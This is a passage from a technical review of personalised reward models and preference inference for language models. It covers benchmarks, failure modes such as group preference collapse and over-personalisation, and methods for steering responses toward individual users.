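When users strongly disagreed, the methods differed by as much as 36%. The best method, which learns an embedding for each user alongside a shared reward model, beat a separate model for each user by up to 6%. On the human data, all the methods performed about equally well except one that retrieved past comparisons and put them in the prompt; its accuracy was close to guessing. This fits RBD's null result, although five annotators are too few to say much about people in general.

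Average accuracy can also hide the users who would gain most from personalization. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. The general reward model predicted this user's choices poorly, a separate personal model predicted them well, and the method with the best average only partly captured their preferences. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for each user. That works for their datasets, which have tens of thousands of comparisons per simulated user, but with only 15 comparisons the results would be mostly noise.

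They also found that personalisation can damage abilities unrelated to taste. They took a reward model that already handled safety and reasoning well, fine-tuned copies of it on individual users' comparisons and tested the copies on RewardBench. Fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries changed little. On the two simulated datasets, the copies predicted preferences better, but their safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%.

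These users probably did not want unsafe answers. The P-SOUPS users differ only in expertise, informativeness and style, so the damage probably came from retraining a general model on narrow data. A method that freezes the shared features and fits only a few user weights changes much less of the model. It could still do harm if a user's weights reversed a feature that correlates with safety, so a developer should repeat the safety tests with a range of real profiles.

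### High scores without the profile

A reward model can score well on a benchmark of personal preferences even if it ignores the individual user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with about five criteria that matter to that user. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that follows the criteria and another that deliberately avoids them, and the reward model has to prefer the first.

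Most of the tested models received only the question and the two responses. If the right choice depended entirely on the user, they would have scored about 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas, and many others scored between 60% and 75%. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria often overlap with general good sense. For example, one user with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most people would expect in a good answer.

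The responses also differed in ways unrelated to the user. Human raters scored the preferred responses between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. Ma and colleagues describe general quality as similarly high for both, but a reward model could use a gap of that size to tell them apart. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" picked the right response 61% to 65% of the time. Because strong reward models do better, the researchers take this result as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but the classifier's accuracy is still well above chance.

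Knowing the user's criteria should still help a great deal. When Gemini 3 Flash received the true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. Real systems have to infer the criteria from the user's earlier questions, which proved difficult. Adding those questions directly to the input made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model trained to predict the criteria from the user's history removed most of this loss, and often made the reward models more accurate than they were without a profile.

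Reward models trained specifically for personalisation gave mixed results. With an eight-billion-parameter language model, a summary of the user's history improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject. With a smaller language model, adding the history lowered an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model's accuracy on lifestyle questions from 71.2% to 68.6%.

The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't show whether a profile predicts the same user's choices across several questions. A personalised model that scores 75% on it may have learned nothing about individual users. It is more informative to measure how far the score falls when the profile is removed and when it is replaced with a stranger's.

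## Where inference fails with complex, conflicting or unstated preferences

A personalised reward model can mispredict a user's choice for three reasons. The user's past choices may never have revealed the relevant preference (a data failure). The choices may have revealed it, but the preference profile may be unable to represent it (a representation failure). Or the profile may represent it, but the model may not use it when predicting the choice (a failure of use).

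All three failures can affect the user who wants short answers to coding questions and long answers to history questions. Five comparisons about coding give no evidence about history. A single brevity weight can't represent both preferences, however many comparisons the user makes. A judge given a profile that states both preferences can still pick the short history answer. Each failure lowers held-out accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't identify the cause. The remedies differ, and more comparisons won't help if the judge doesn't apply the profile it was given.

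### Many preferences, few of them revealed

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that work with the same simulated user over many sessions. The users have 43 preferences on average. Each preference is a rule with a condition and an action, and rules that conflict with one another belong to the same conflict group.

The paper lists all 43 preferences of one user, a senior software engineer, with 15 conflict groups among them. The engineer wants a detailed, step-by-step derivation when the topic involves complex algorithms or mathematics, but no more than three sentences after saying "quick question". A language model played the engineer in 20 sessions and stepped in 48 times to enforce a preference, but the sessions revealed only 10 of the 43 preferences.

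Both sides emerged in only one conflict group, the one about how independently the assistant should act. The engineer wants it to carry out clear instructions immediately but to confirm its plan before a complex task. The preference for detailed derivations also emerged, but the three-sentence limit did not. A system that learned perfectly from all 20 sessions would therefore still give a long answer to a quick question about an algorithm.

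Conflicts take longer to discover than single preferences. If each session revealed one of the 43 preferences at random, 20 sessions would reveal about 43 × (1 − (42/43)²⁰) ≈ 16 of them. Any given preference would have a 38% chance of appearing, but the chance of seeing both preferences in a given conflicting pair would be only 14%. Until both have appeared, the system has no reason to think that the one it has seen conflicts with another.

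However, the figure of 10 in 43 is poor evidence of how quickly real people reveal their preferences. The ten are the first ten in the engineer's profile, which would happen by chance about once in two billion draws. The sessions were on hard mathematics problems, yet the engineer revealed a rule about writing documentation and none of the rules about algebra, calculus or proofs. The simulator probably drew mainly on the top of the list.

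Hao and colleagues' remedy, VARS, stores each preference as a card with its condition and action. A small model extracts the cards from the conversation. It finds 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of what it extracts is correct. For each request, a ranking model scores how relevant each conditional card is, and VARS adds a bonus based on a list of numbers that describes the user. VARS adjusts these numbers to raise the bonus for cards used before a satisfied reply and lower it for cards used before a complaint. It then adds the three highest-scoring cards to the assistant's prompt, along with preferences that apply everywhere.

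The table covers 60 simulated users with 60 sessions each.

| What the assistant received from earlier sessions | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.3% | 29.2% |
| Every extracted preference | 50.9% | 33.4% |
| Retrieved cards, without the user's numbers | 52.0% | 44.3% |
| Written summaries of past sessions | 54.4% | 28.8% |
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% |

Supplying every extracted preference was worse than supplying none, so collecting more preferences can fix a lack of data but leave the assistant failing to use what it has. Hao and colleagues report that their assistant, a model with eight billion parameters, often treated the rules in its prompt as background information instead of instructions. A stronger model might cope better with a long list. VARS did best, but its lead over written summaries in tasks solved could be due to chance. The users'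 numbers also had almost no correlation (0.04) with how many preferences two users shared.

No method of storing or retrieving cards can recover the 33 preferences that the engineer never revealed. Asking about them directly would take many questions, since AMPLe's error grew even when the number of attributes rose only from two to four.

### Preferences that the user never stated

A system can sometimes infer an unstated preference from related ones. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RealPref, a benchmark of 100 fictional users. Each user has ten original preferences and three unstated ones that share a reason with them. One user prefers street food to fine dining and quirky boutique hotels to chains, and likes unconventional make-up. GPT-4.1 inferred from this apparent wish for novelty that the user would choose independent films over formulaic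 blockbusters.

The conversation history contains only the original preferences, and in this test users reveal them indirectly. For example, a user says in one session that they will try the gym, later complains that they can't stick with it, and finally mentions enjoying a dance class. The model then answers an open question where an unstated preference applies. Claude Sonnet 4 rates the answer from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality.

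The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B-A22B Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Newer models exist, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which Lu and colleagues tested. Models scored lower on the unstated preferences than on the original ones. Adding a one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences raised every model's score on the unstated ones. The Qwen, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models then scored higher than they had on the original preferences without the reminder, but the two GPT-5 models stayed below their original scores.

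Without a reminder, the other five models made little use of any preference when writing freely. Their original scores were therefore easy to beat, and beating them does not mean that these models generalise better than GPT-5. The GPT-5 models already used the original preferences without a reminder, and the gap that remained after the reminder more likely reflects the difficulty of the inference itself.

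For the original preferences, Guo and colleagues largely ruled out a data failure. They showed people only the relevant part of the conversation and a multiple-choice question about the preference. People answered 98% of the questions correctly when the user had hinted at the preference through style or emotion, and 96% when it emerged from experiences over several sessions. These figures are somewhat inflated because the right option often stood out from the others. A model that saw no conversation still picked it 56% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

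Relevant remarks are harder to find in a full conversation history. The GPT-5 models' scores fell at every step as the history grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. A memory system that summarises across sessions helped with indirect evidence. With Qwen3-235B writing the answers, this system scored 4.29 for awareness when preferences emerged from experience, compared with 3.70 for retrieval of similar passages. When users had stated their preferences directly, the two methods scored about the same (4.48 and 4.45).

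The benchmark measures agreement with GPT-4.1's inferences about invented people, a weakness that better models cannot fix. Guo and colleagues required each inference to stay within neighbouring subjects, but the example above moves from food, hotels and make-up to film. Many people who eat street food must also enjoy blockbusters. A correlation learned from real users' choices, like the one between coding and history weights in an earlier section, would be a safer basis for such a guess than a shared reason that merely sounds plausible.

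### When only some preferences change

An accurate profile can also go out of date, often only in part. A user who starts wanting detailed answers instead of short ones still wants the facts to be correct. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a method for this case. The system picks one of several responses, receives the user's rating of that response only, and updates its predictions.

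The system tracks its confidence with the matrix

A = λI + Σ g gᵀ,

where g is a list of features computed from the user and a rated response, and λ sets the initial uncertainty. The uncertainty about a new response is √(gᵀ A⁻¹ g). Each rating reduces uncertainty and none restores it. After a change of taste, the system can therefore keep choosing by the old taste with full confidence.

The usual remedy is to discount all old data equally. Suppose λ = 1 and nine ratings each provide one unit of evidence on brevity and one on formality, so the estimate for each feature has a variance of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The user's taste for brevity then reverses. Discounting the data until the variance reaches 0.5 removes the equivalent of eight of the nine ratings for both features, although the user's taste for formality has not changed.

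PEARL instead restores uncertainty where its predictions go wrong. If the rating r differs from the prediction r̂ by more than the user's recent average error, it applies

A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η (r − r̂)² g gᵀ,

where η controls the size of the change, and a cap prevents uncertainty from exceeding its initial level. PEARL also tries uncertain responses more often for users whose ratings it has been predicting badly.

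This only partly separates old from new, because g describes the response, not the preference that changed. A surprising answer that is both long and formal raises uncertainty about both qualities. If brevity and formality are independent and normally distributed across responses, the squared-error term raises the variance on average three times as much for brevity as for formality. Reacting only to large errors increases that ratio, but some sound knowledge about formality is still lost. In their proof that targeted forgetting wastes nothing, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy assume that the added uncertainty falls exactly on the preferences that changed.

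The main test on PRISM reversed all the ratings of half the users after initial training. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Forgetting everything outside a recent window | 0.560 |
| Always choosing the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| PEARL without targeted forgetting | 0.616 |
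| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Best available response | 0.875 |

When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and always choosing the highest prediction scored 0.684, so the method does only slightly worse when there is nothing to forget.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy designed PEARL for partial changes in a user's preferences, which this test does not include. A reversed user dislikes everything they used to like, including accurate and helpful answers, while the other users' preferences stay the same. The accompanying simulation also reverses every preference. PEARL's advantage over the recent window may therefore come largely from keeping data about the unaffected users. To show that PEARL can keep one person's taste for formality while relearning their taste for brevity, a test would have to reverse only the brevity part of that person's ratings.

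PEARL could also fail when a user switches between contexts. If the features don't separate coding from history, PEARL would treat each switch between the two topics as a change in the user's preferences. It would then repeatedly unlearn preferences that the user still has.

### Falling back on what most people like

When a model can't use evidence about a user, its best prediction is what most users like. Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026), in *PrefMoE*, found that answers drifted towards the popular choice even when the user's preferences were in the prompt, and named this group preference collapse. Unlike in posterior collapse, the information about the user is present.

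One study examined models that answer questions about images for 50 users. Its measure of collapse was how often a model, asked a yes-or-no question about something the user does not like, wrongly said yes when that thing was more popular than an item the user does like. For example, a model might say that someone who prefers another kind of exercise likes yoga, because yoga is the most common choice.

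| Model and method | Preference questions answered correctly | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, preferences in the prompt | 33.9% | 62.3% |
| The same, fine-tuned on all users | 44.1% | 34.3% |
| The same, with PrefMoE | 67.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, preferences in the prompt | 46.0% | 50.2% |
| The same, fine-tuned on all users | 59.5% | 40.2% |
| The same, with PrefMoE | 78.9% | 11.0% |

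A model that accepts items too readily also scores badly on this measure, regardless of what it has learned about popularity. Comparing the result with how often the model wrongly accepts unpopular items would separate a bias toward popular items from a general tendency to accept.

Lyu and colleagues suggest two causes. During training, common preferences can swamp rare ones, so the model never forms a distinct picture of the unusual user. When answering, the model can fail to pick out which stored preference the question concerns. PrefMoE has a remedy for each. It divides preferences into five facets (entertainment, travel, lifestyle, shopping and fashion) and represents user i in facet f as

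z_if = z̄_f + Δ_if,

a shared average plus a personal deviation. Training gives extra weight to rare preferences and discourages the deviations in different facets from overlapping. A selector then decides from the image and question how much each facet should count.

The researchers added these parts one at a time to LLaVA-1.5-7B. A basic list of numbers for each user left collapse at 60.3%. Learning from users' photos and descriptions cut it to 33.3%, the largest single improvement, although this part concerns who the user is, not what they prefer. Protecting rare preferences raised preference accuracy from 57.0% to 61.3% but hardly changed collapse. Collapse then fell to 22.8% with the addition of artificial users with recombined preferences, to 14.6% when the facets were kept distinct, and to 12.3% with the selector. Separating the facets therefore explains only part of the improvement.

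Facets keep a user's taste in clothes from interfering with their taste in holidays. They don't separate two tastes within one facet, such as quiet holidays with parents and lively ones with friends, because each facet holds one deviation per user. PrefMoE also looks up each user by an identifier learned in training, so these results don't cover new users.

### Reward models that barely respond to the request

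Storing the right preference is useful only if the reward model changes its scores in response. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this by stating the preference in the request, so the model does not have to infer anything about the user. The benchmark's 1,097 cases cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each case has four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and four requests, each written so that a different response fits best. In a case about armed robbery, one request calls for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

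A reward model that ignored these differences would rank the four responses in the same order for all four requests. Its top-ranked response would be right for one request, so its accuracy would be 25%. If it compared any two responses for the two requests they suit, it would be right for one request and wrong for the other, so its accuracy would be 50%.

Across 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 49.3% when choosing among four responses and 70.0% when choosing between two. If a model either follows the requests for a given pair or ignores them and is right half the time, 70% accuracy means it follows them for only 40% of pairs. The most accurate model on pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored about 73% in chat and safety, 68% in writing and 66% in reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical and coding answers leave less room for differences in style, which makes the right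 one harder to spot.

They also wrote each request in three ways. Skywork's model ranked all four responses identically under all three wordings 58% of the time, while Qwen3-235B, asked to write out a full ranking, did so only 16% of the time. Stable rankings don't show that a model follows the requests, since a model that ignored every request would be perfectly stable. Two language models used as reward models came close to this, choosing correctly in only about 55% of pairs while being roughly as stable as Skywork's model.

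Larger models didn't solve the problem. Qwen3-235B was only three points more accurate on pairs than the best prompted model with seven billion parameters. Training on examples where the preference reverses may work better, as it did for Pitis and colleagues' context-aware reward model. Some errors may come from the benchmark, because language models wrote its requests and responses, and more than one response may suit a request.

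These results suggest that a written profile can have only a limited effect. If a reward model's scores hardly change when the current request calls for plain language, they are unlikely to change more when a profile says the user likes plain language. Replacing the user's profile with a stranger's would then hardly change accuracy, even if users' tastes differ.

### Applying a preference where it does not belong

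Language models that write answers often make the opposite mistake and rely too much on a stored preference. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test cases of over-personalisation, built from the long conversation histories of 20 people. Some questions are unrelated to the user's stored interests. Others test whether the model will agree with a user's false belief, or give nearly the same answer to several different questions.

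Adding a memory system lowered the models' overall scores by 26% to 61%. On unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory. Its score fell to 77.6 with a simple system that retrieves similar passages, and to 38.0 with MemU, which also summarises information about the user. A model without memory can hardly bring up personal details, so some drop was inevitable, but MemU's score is still low.

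Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two steps. The memory systems return stored facts even when none is relevant, and the model then lets those facts influence its answer too much. Per token, the models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but the finding is consistent with the scores. The researchers tried filtering the memories and compressing them. Both helped a little, but often worsened personalisation where it was wanted.

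Retrieving fewer memories isn't enough when the remembered preference is relevant to the subject but wrong for the situation. Lu and colleagues isolate this case in PairPref, which has 1,227 pairs of situations like the hand-poured coffee example. With 5 items in memory instead of 16, the share of pairs in which the models chose correctly in both situations changed by −2.0 to +4.6 percentage points.

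The models that Lu and colleagues tested often recognised the right answer but failed to write it. When given four ready-made replies, the best model chose suitable ones in both situations 66.4% of the time. For the pairs of situations where a model chose correctly both times, its own written answers still applied the preference in both 72% to 92% of the time, even though it suited only one. A stricter instruction, which pointed out that a preference can be true without being applicable, improved the models' choices more than their writing. With it, Claude Opus 5 chose the preference-based reply in the wrong situation 3.6% of the time, down from 11.5%.

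This is the clearest case of a model failing to use a preference, because it has both the preference and the situation and can combine them when choosing. That ability is mildly encouraging for reward models, which only have to compare finished responses.

### Tests that tell the failures apart

A developer can locate a failure by changing one part of the system at a time.

| Failure | What to change | Result that points to this failure |
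|---|---|---|
| Use | Give the model the user's true preference in the form it normally reads | It still favours the wrong response |
| Representation | Fit the profile to plenty of choices from every relevant context | Accuracy stays low on further choices from the same contexts |
| Data | Add choices from a context missing from the user's history | Accuracy in that context rises |

It makes sense to test first whether a reward model uses the user's profile, because a model that doesn't use it will still fail even if the developer improves the profile or adds data. RMGAP and PairPref test this. In Personalized RewardBench, by contrast, the main difficulty was inferring the user's criteria, not using them.

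A model can also fail to use a preference at different points. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing its responses to true-or-false questions with its written answers. If the model recognises the preference in a question but doesn't mention it when writing, it has failed to recall the preference. If it mentions the preference but recommends something that conflicts with it, it has failed to plan the answer around the preference.

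A single brevity weight would fail the representation test for the coding-and-history user. With separate weights for the two topics, a few history choices would raise accuracy on history questions, indicating that data were missing. EpiPersona's lower accuracy in unfamiliar conversations could come from an inadequate representation or from missing data, and adding some of the user's choices from the new situations would help to tell which. If old choices contradict recent ones, refitting the profile to the recent ones alone can reveal whether the user has changed.

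With real people, the developer cannot give the model a preference that is known to be true. The closest substitutes are a profile the user has read and corrected, or an artificial preference planted in real data. The developer also needs some users to repeat their choices, because low accuracy may come mostly from noise, which none of the three repairs would reduce.

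## Using the profile to produce responses the user prefers

A preference profile that predicts a user's choices helps the user only when it changes the responses they receive. A developer can generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward, use the reward model to steer the writing word by word, train a language model to write for any given profile, or put the preferences in the prompt without using a reward model. Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks finished responses, but it is a poor guide to how well the model steers writing word by word.

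### Choosing among finished responses

A reward model picks the best of several responses by ranking complete answers to the same prompt, the task it was trained for, but the benefit depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose the user's true liking for the candidates and the model's scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model then ranks two random candidates correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so an accuracy of 60%, typical for PRISM, implies ρ ≈ 0.31. Among eight candidates, the user's true favourite is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, while the model's pick is only 0.31 × 1.42 ≈ 0.44 above it. Increasing the pool to 64 candidates raises the latter figure to about 0.72. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because noise in users' choices lowers measured accuracy. However, a larger pool is also more likely to contain a response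 that the model badly overrates.

The pool of candidates also limits what selection can achieve. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) compares candidates in pairs, with several judges each voting on one aspect of quality. A user who wants short solutions can add a judge for conciseness and give its vote more weight, without any training. On competition mathematics problems, this made the selected solutions shorter, but the selected solution can never be shorter than the shortest candidate. If all the candidates are similar, as ordinary samples from language models tend to be, even a perfect profile makes little difference.

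### Steering word by word

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward model while the language model is writing. At each step the language model proposes its likeliest next tokens, and the system picks the token v with the highest value of

ln π(v | x, y₍<t₎) + λ r_u(x, y₍<t₎, v).

Here π is the probability the language model gives to v after the prompt x and the text so far, y₍<t₎, and λ sets how strongly the user's reward influences the choice. Suppose an answer could open with "Historically", with probability 0.6, or "Yes", with probability 0.2. Their log probabilities are −0.51 and −1.61. If the user's rewards for the two openings are 0.1 and 0.9, λ = 1 gives totals of −0.41 and −0.71, so the system writes "Historically". With λ = 2 the totals are −0.31 and 0.19, so it writes "Yes".

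Guiding a response as it is generated requires the reward model to score unfinished text, but most reward models are trained on complete responses. For example, a short answer and a long one have the same length after three words, so a reward model that correctly ranks every pair of finished answers by length may give no useful guidance until the answer is nearly complete.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether accuracy on finished pairs predicts how well a reward model guides decoding. They introduced a measure called policy accuracy. For each response in a held-out comparison, they add up the decoding score over all its tokens,

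s(y) = Σₜ [ ln π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) + λ r_u(x, y₍<t₎, yₜ) ].

Policy accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher combined score. It uses existing responses to test the score that would guide the writing of new ones. The paper's baseline without a reward model averages over tokens instead of summing over them, so differences in response length may affect comparisons with that baseline.

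The table shows results for new users on the Reddit summaries, where the language model has 1.7 billion parameters.

| Method | Held-out accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| A separate small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Population-only model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF, adapted to score single responses | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| No reward model | – | 64.6% |

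Only LoRe improved on the unguided language model. PAL had the highest held-out accuracy, 87.0%, but could not guide decoding. Rezk and colleagues compared the methods' rankings by held-out accuracy and by policy accuracy using Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 across three sizes of language model. A value of 0.2 means that the method with the higher held-out accuracy also had the higher policy accuracy in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation covers only eight methods, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

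On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. The population-only model was 9.5 points more accurate than VPL at ranking finished responses, but the two had about the same policy accuracy, at 64.5% for the population-only model and between 63.8% and 66.4% for VPL. This test used one comparison from each of 139 users, so the standard error is about four points. On all the new users' held-out comparisons, the population-only model ranked finished responses better than every personalised method. This is consistent with the results of Eldagla and colleagues, who found no reliable gain from personal weights.

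### Comparing the output with what users wrote

Policy accuracy still doesn't measure whether the system writes what the user wants. Rezk and colleagues therefore built Pref-LaMP, which contains researchers' abstracts and paper titles. In each comparison, the chosen response is the author's real title and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. The system also writes its own title, which Rezk and colleagues compare with the real one.

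Their main measure, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that two texts share. Suppose the real title is "Learning user preferences from few comparisons" and the system writes "Inferring user preferences from comparisons". Four of the system's five words appear in the real title, which has six words. ROUGE-1 usually combines the two fractions, 0.80 and 0.67, in a harmonic mean, which gives 0.73, or 73 on a scale of 100.

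| Size of language model (parameters) | No guidance | Population-only reward model | Best personalised reward model | Retrieved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

The last column shows the results of prompting the model with eight of the user's past comparisons, which the system retrieves for their similarity to the new task. For the seven-billion-parameter model, this prompting beat the best personalised reward model by 2.9 points. The two smallest models did better with reward guidance, presumably because they make less use of examples.

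Personalising the reward model barely improved the titles at any size. With the largest language model, LoRe and the population-only model were 0.01 points apart, although their held-out accuracies were 65.6% and 85.0%. That gap in accuracy may have little to do with taste, because the rejected title belongs to another paper and a reward model can often identify the real one by matching it to the abstract, whoever the author is.

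Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieved examples over personalised reward models for language models with at least three billion parameters. Their evidence supports this for reward-guided decoding with reward models of at most half a billion parameters. They did not test choosing among finished responses, which they considered too slow, or training a separate language model for each user, which they considered too resource-intensive. Some of retrieval's advantage may also come from vocabulary, since an author's earlier titles on a similar topic probably share words with the new one.

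The study also helps explain why earlier papers reported success. When each reward model scored its own guided titles against unguided ones, the population-only model rated its own higher 99.9% of the time. GenARM, a population-only model designed to score text token by token, did so 99.8% of the time with the largest language model, although its guided titles were slightly worse than the unguided ones by ROUGE-1. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) has a similar circularity, because the language model that provides the preference feedback for training also computes the win rates. High win rates there show that training matched that model's preferences, which may differ from a person's.

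### Putting the preferences in the prompt

Putting the user's preferences in the prompt requires no reward model, but the language model has to understand them and act on them. The system also has to decide what to write in the prompt. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, compared several ways of doing this on simulated users who reveal themselves only through how they phrase their requests. A random rule links each user's style to a preference about responses. For example, enthusiastic users might prefer persuasive answers in one run and unpersuasive ones in another. Because each preference is as likely as its opposite, stereotypes about users don't help, and a judge's general preference for some kinds of answer cancels out on average. A model that ignores the user should therefore win half the time.

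The best method was routing, in which a classifier reads the user's earlier requests and picks one of 20 instructions, each telling the language model to follow or avoid one of ten stylistic qualities. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the routed answers beat unpersonalised ones 64% of the time excluding ties, or 1.79 wins for every loss. Adding summaries of similar users' preferences to the prompt raised the score less than a quarter as much. Using a learned list of numbers instead of words brought no significant improvement.

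This router gives a user the same instruction for every prompt, so it can't serve the coding-and-history user. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) instead uses a language model to estimate which of six answer styles would be worst for each question a student asks. This captured changes in a user's preferences between questions better than estimating the best style did.

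A router can also choose which model responds. In *TasteRoute* (2026), a personalized router chose video generators better than a pooled router once it had about ten labelled groups of videos from the user. The two did about equally well when the budget was below $1.10 per video, because few generators were affordable.

Preferences in the prompt can change more than the user intended. *Remembered as Brief* includes 20 questions about choices that depend on the user's values. With neutral information in memory, at most 3% of answers recommended an option without explaining the trade-off. Such answers were more common with a cue for brevity in memory, and most common with a planted preference. The user may not realise that the stored preference determined the recommendation.

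Some users also seem to gain much more than others. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), users who give expressive feedback preferred answers written with their profile 62.8% of the time, compared with 38.1% for users who respond only lightly. Assistants that shortened their answers more when given a profile also did worse. Better prompts may not solve these problems. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested eight models with five remedies, including providing an accurate history of the user's preferences and picking the best of five answers. None consistently improved how the models adapted, and prompting often made them hedge everywhere.

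When a preference is hard to put into words, a developer can change the language model's internal activations instead. *UPSHIFT* (2026) derives a direction for each user and shifts the activations along it. In a test with 40 simulated users and an eight-billion-parameter model, responses shifted towards the user's preferences scored about 240 Elo points higher than responses shifted away from them. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 80% of the time. This compares shifts in opposite directions, so it exaggerates the gain over an ordinary response.

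### Combining several preferences while writing

A user who wants answers that are both concise and playful needs a system that can apply two preferences at once. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPer*, do this with a small classifier that reads the text so far. For every possible next token, it estimates the probability that the text fits each preference. The system then chooses tokens with probability proportional to

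π(v | x, y₍<t₎) × p(c₁ | x, y₍<t₎, v)^α₁ × p(c₂ | x, y₍<t₎, v)^α₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the two preferences and α₁ and α₂ set their influence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, with ln p(c₁) and ln p(c₂) as reward features and α₁ and α₂ as user weights.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the preferences are independent given the text so far, so learning that the answer will be concise must not change the probability that it will be rigorous. This assumption can fail badly for a user who wants a proof that is both concise and rigorous.

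Suppose an answer can begin with opening A or opening B, to which the language model assigns equal probability. Half of the answers that begin with A are one-line assertions, which are concise but not rigorous, and the other half are long, complete proofs. Of the answers that begin with B, 20% are compact, complete proofs and the rest are long and not rigorous.

| Opening | Concise | Rigorous | Product | Actually both |
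|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

With α₁ = α₂ = 1, the system picks opening A with probability 0.25/0.29, or 86%, although A never leads to the answer the user wants. More accurate classifiers would not help, because the four individual probabilities are already correct. The system would need to estimate the probability of both qualities together, which requires examples of text that has both. Doing this for every combination of d preferences means handling up to 2^d cases, which the independence assumption avoids.

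Su and colleagues checked the assumption that preferences are independent by measuring correlations between reward scores for their six preferences: elementary level, PhD level, concise, verbose, playful and harsh. Opposites such as concise and verbose had strong negative correlations, but the method never combines those, and most other correlations were low. The check used finished texts that a prompt had steered towards one preference, so it doesn't show whether two preferences are independent halfway through an answer, when the method multiplies them. The classifier's probabilities also add up to 1 across the six preferences, so a text that is perfectly concise and playful can't score close to 1 on both.

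CLIPer did about as well as asking for the preferences in the prompt, winning 53.0% of the time with one preference, 50.5% with two and 53.2% with three. In a small study, six PhD students judged answers to 50 questions, with each answer meant to be elementary, playful and concise, and CLIPer won 65.3% of the time. CLIPer may help most with preferences that a developer can learn from examples but can't state, which these experiments did not test.

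### Training a language model on synthetic users

Training a language model against a reward model puts more pressure on that reward model than choosing among eight answers does. Training can move the language model towards unfamiliar kinds of response, where the reward model's scores may be wrong. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, avoid a separate reward model. Their language model reads a few of the user's past comparisons and a new prompt, and training raises the probability of the response this user chose relative to the one the user rejected. For each pair, let

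h = ln[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − ln[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)],

where π₀ is the model before training and π also sees the user's past comparisons. Training minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, and going beyond it increases the penalty, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

Singh and colleagues generated more than a million comparisons from synthetic users. To make the responses differ, they asked language models to list several viewpoints on a question and then answer from each. Short personas led to inconsistent choices, such as vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next, so they had GPT-4o add details to a persona until it determined the choice. This lowered the average entropy of repeated choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly a change from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. Two choices at 97–3 agree 94% of the time, compared with 68% for the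 real people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

The main test used 1,500 synthetic personas with varied questions. FSPO's answers beat the original model's 82.6% of the time. This rose to 90.3% when the model first wrote a description of the user, almost as high as the 90.9% for a model given the true persona. Training with the same objective but without the user's comparisons reached 72.4%, so much of the improvement did not depend on knowing the user. Another test used 550 synthetic users whose expertise could vary by subject, which is closer to the coding-and-history user. FSPO won 91.8% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a model that had the same comparisons in its prompt but no FSPO training.

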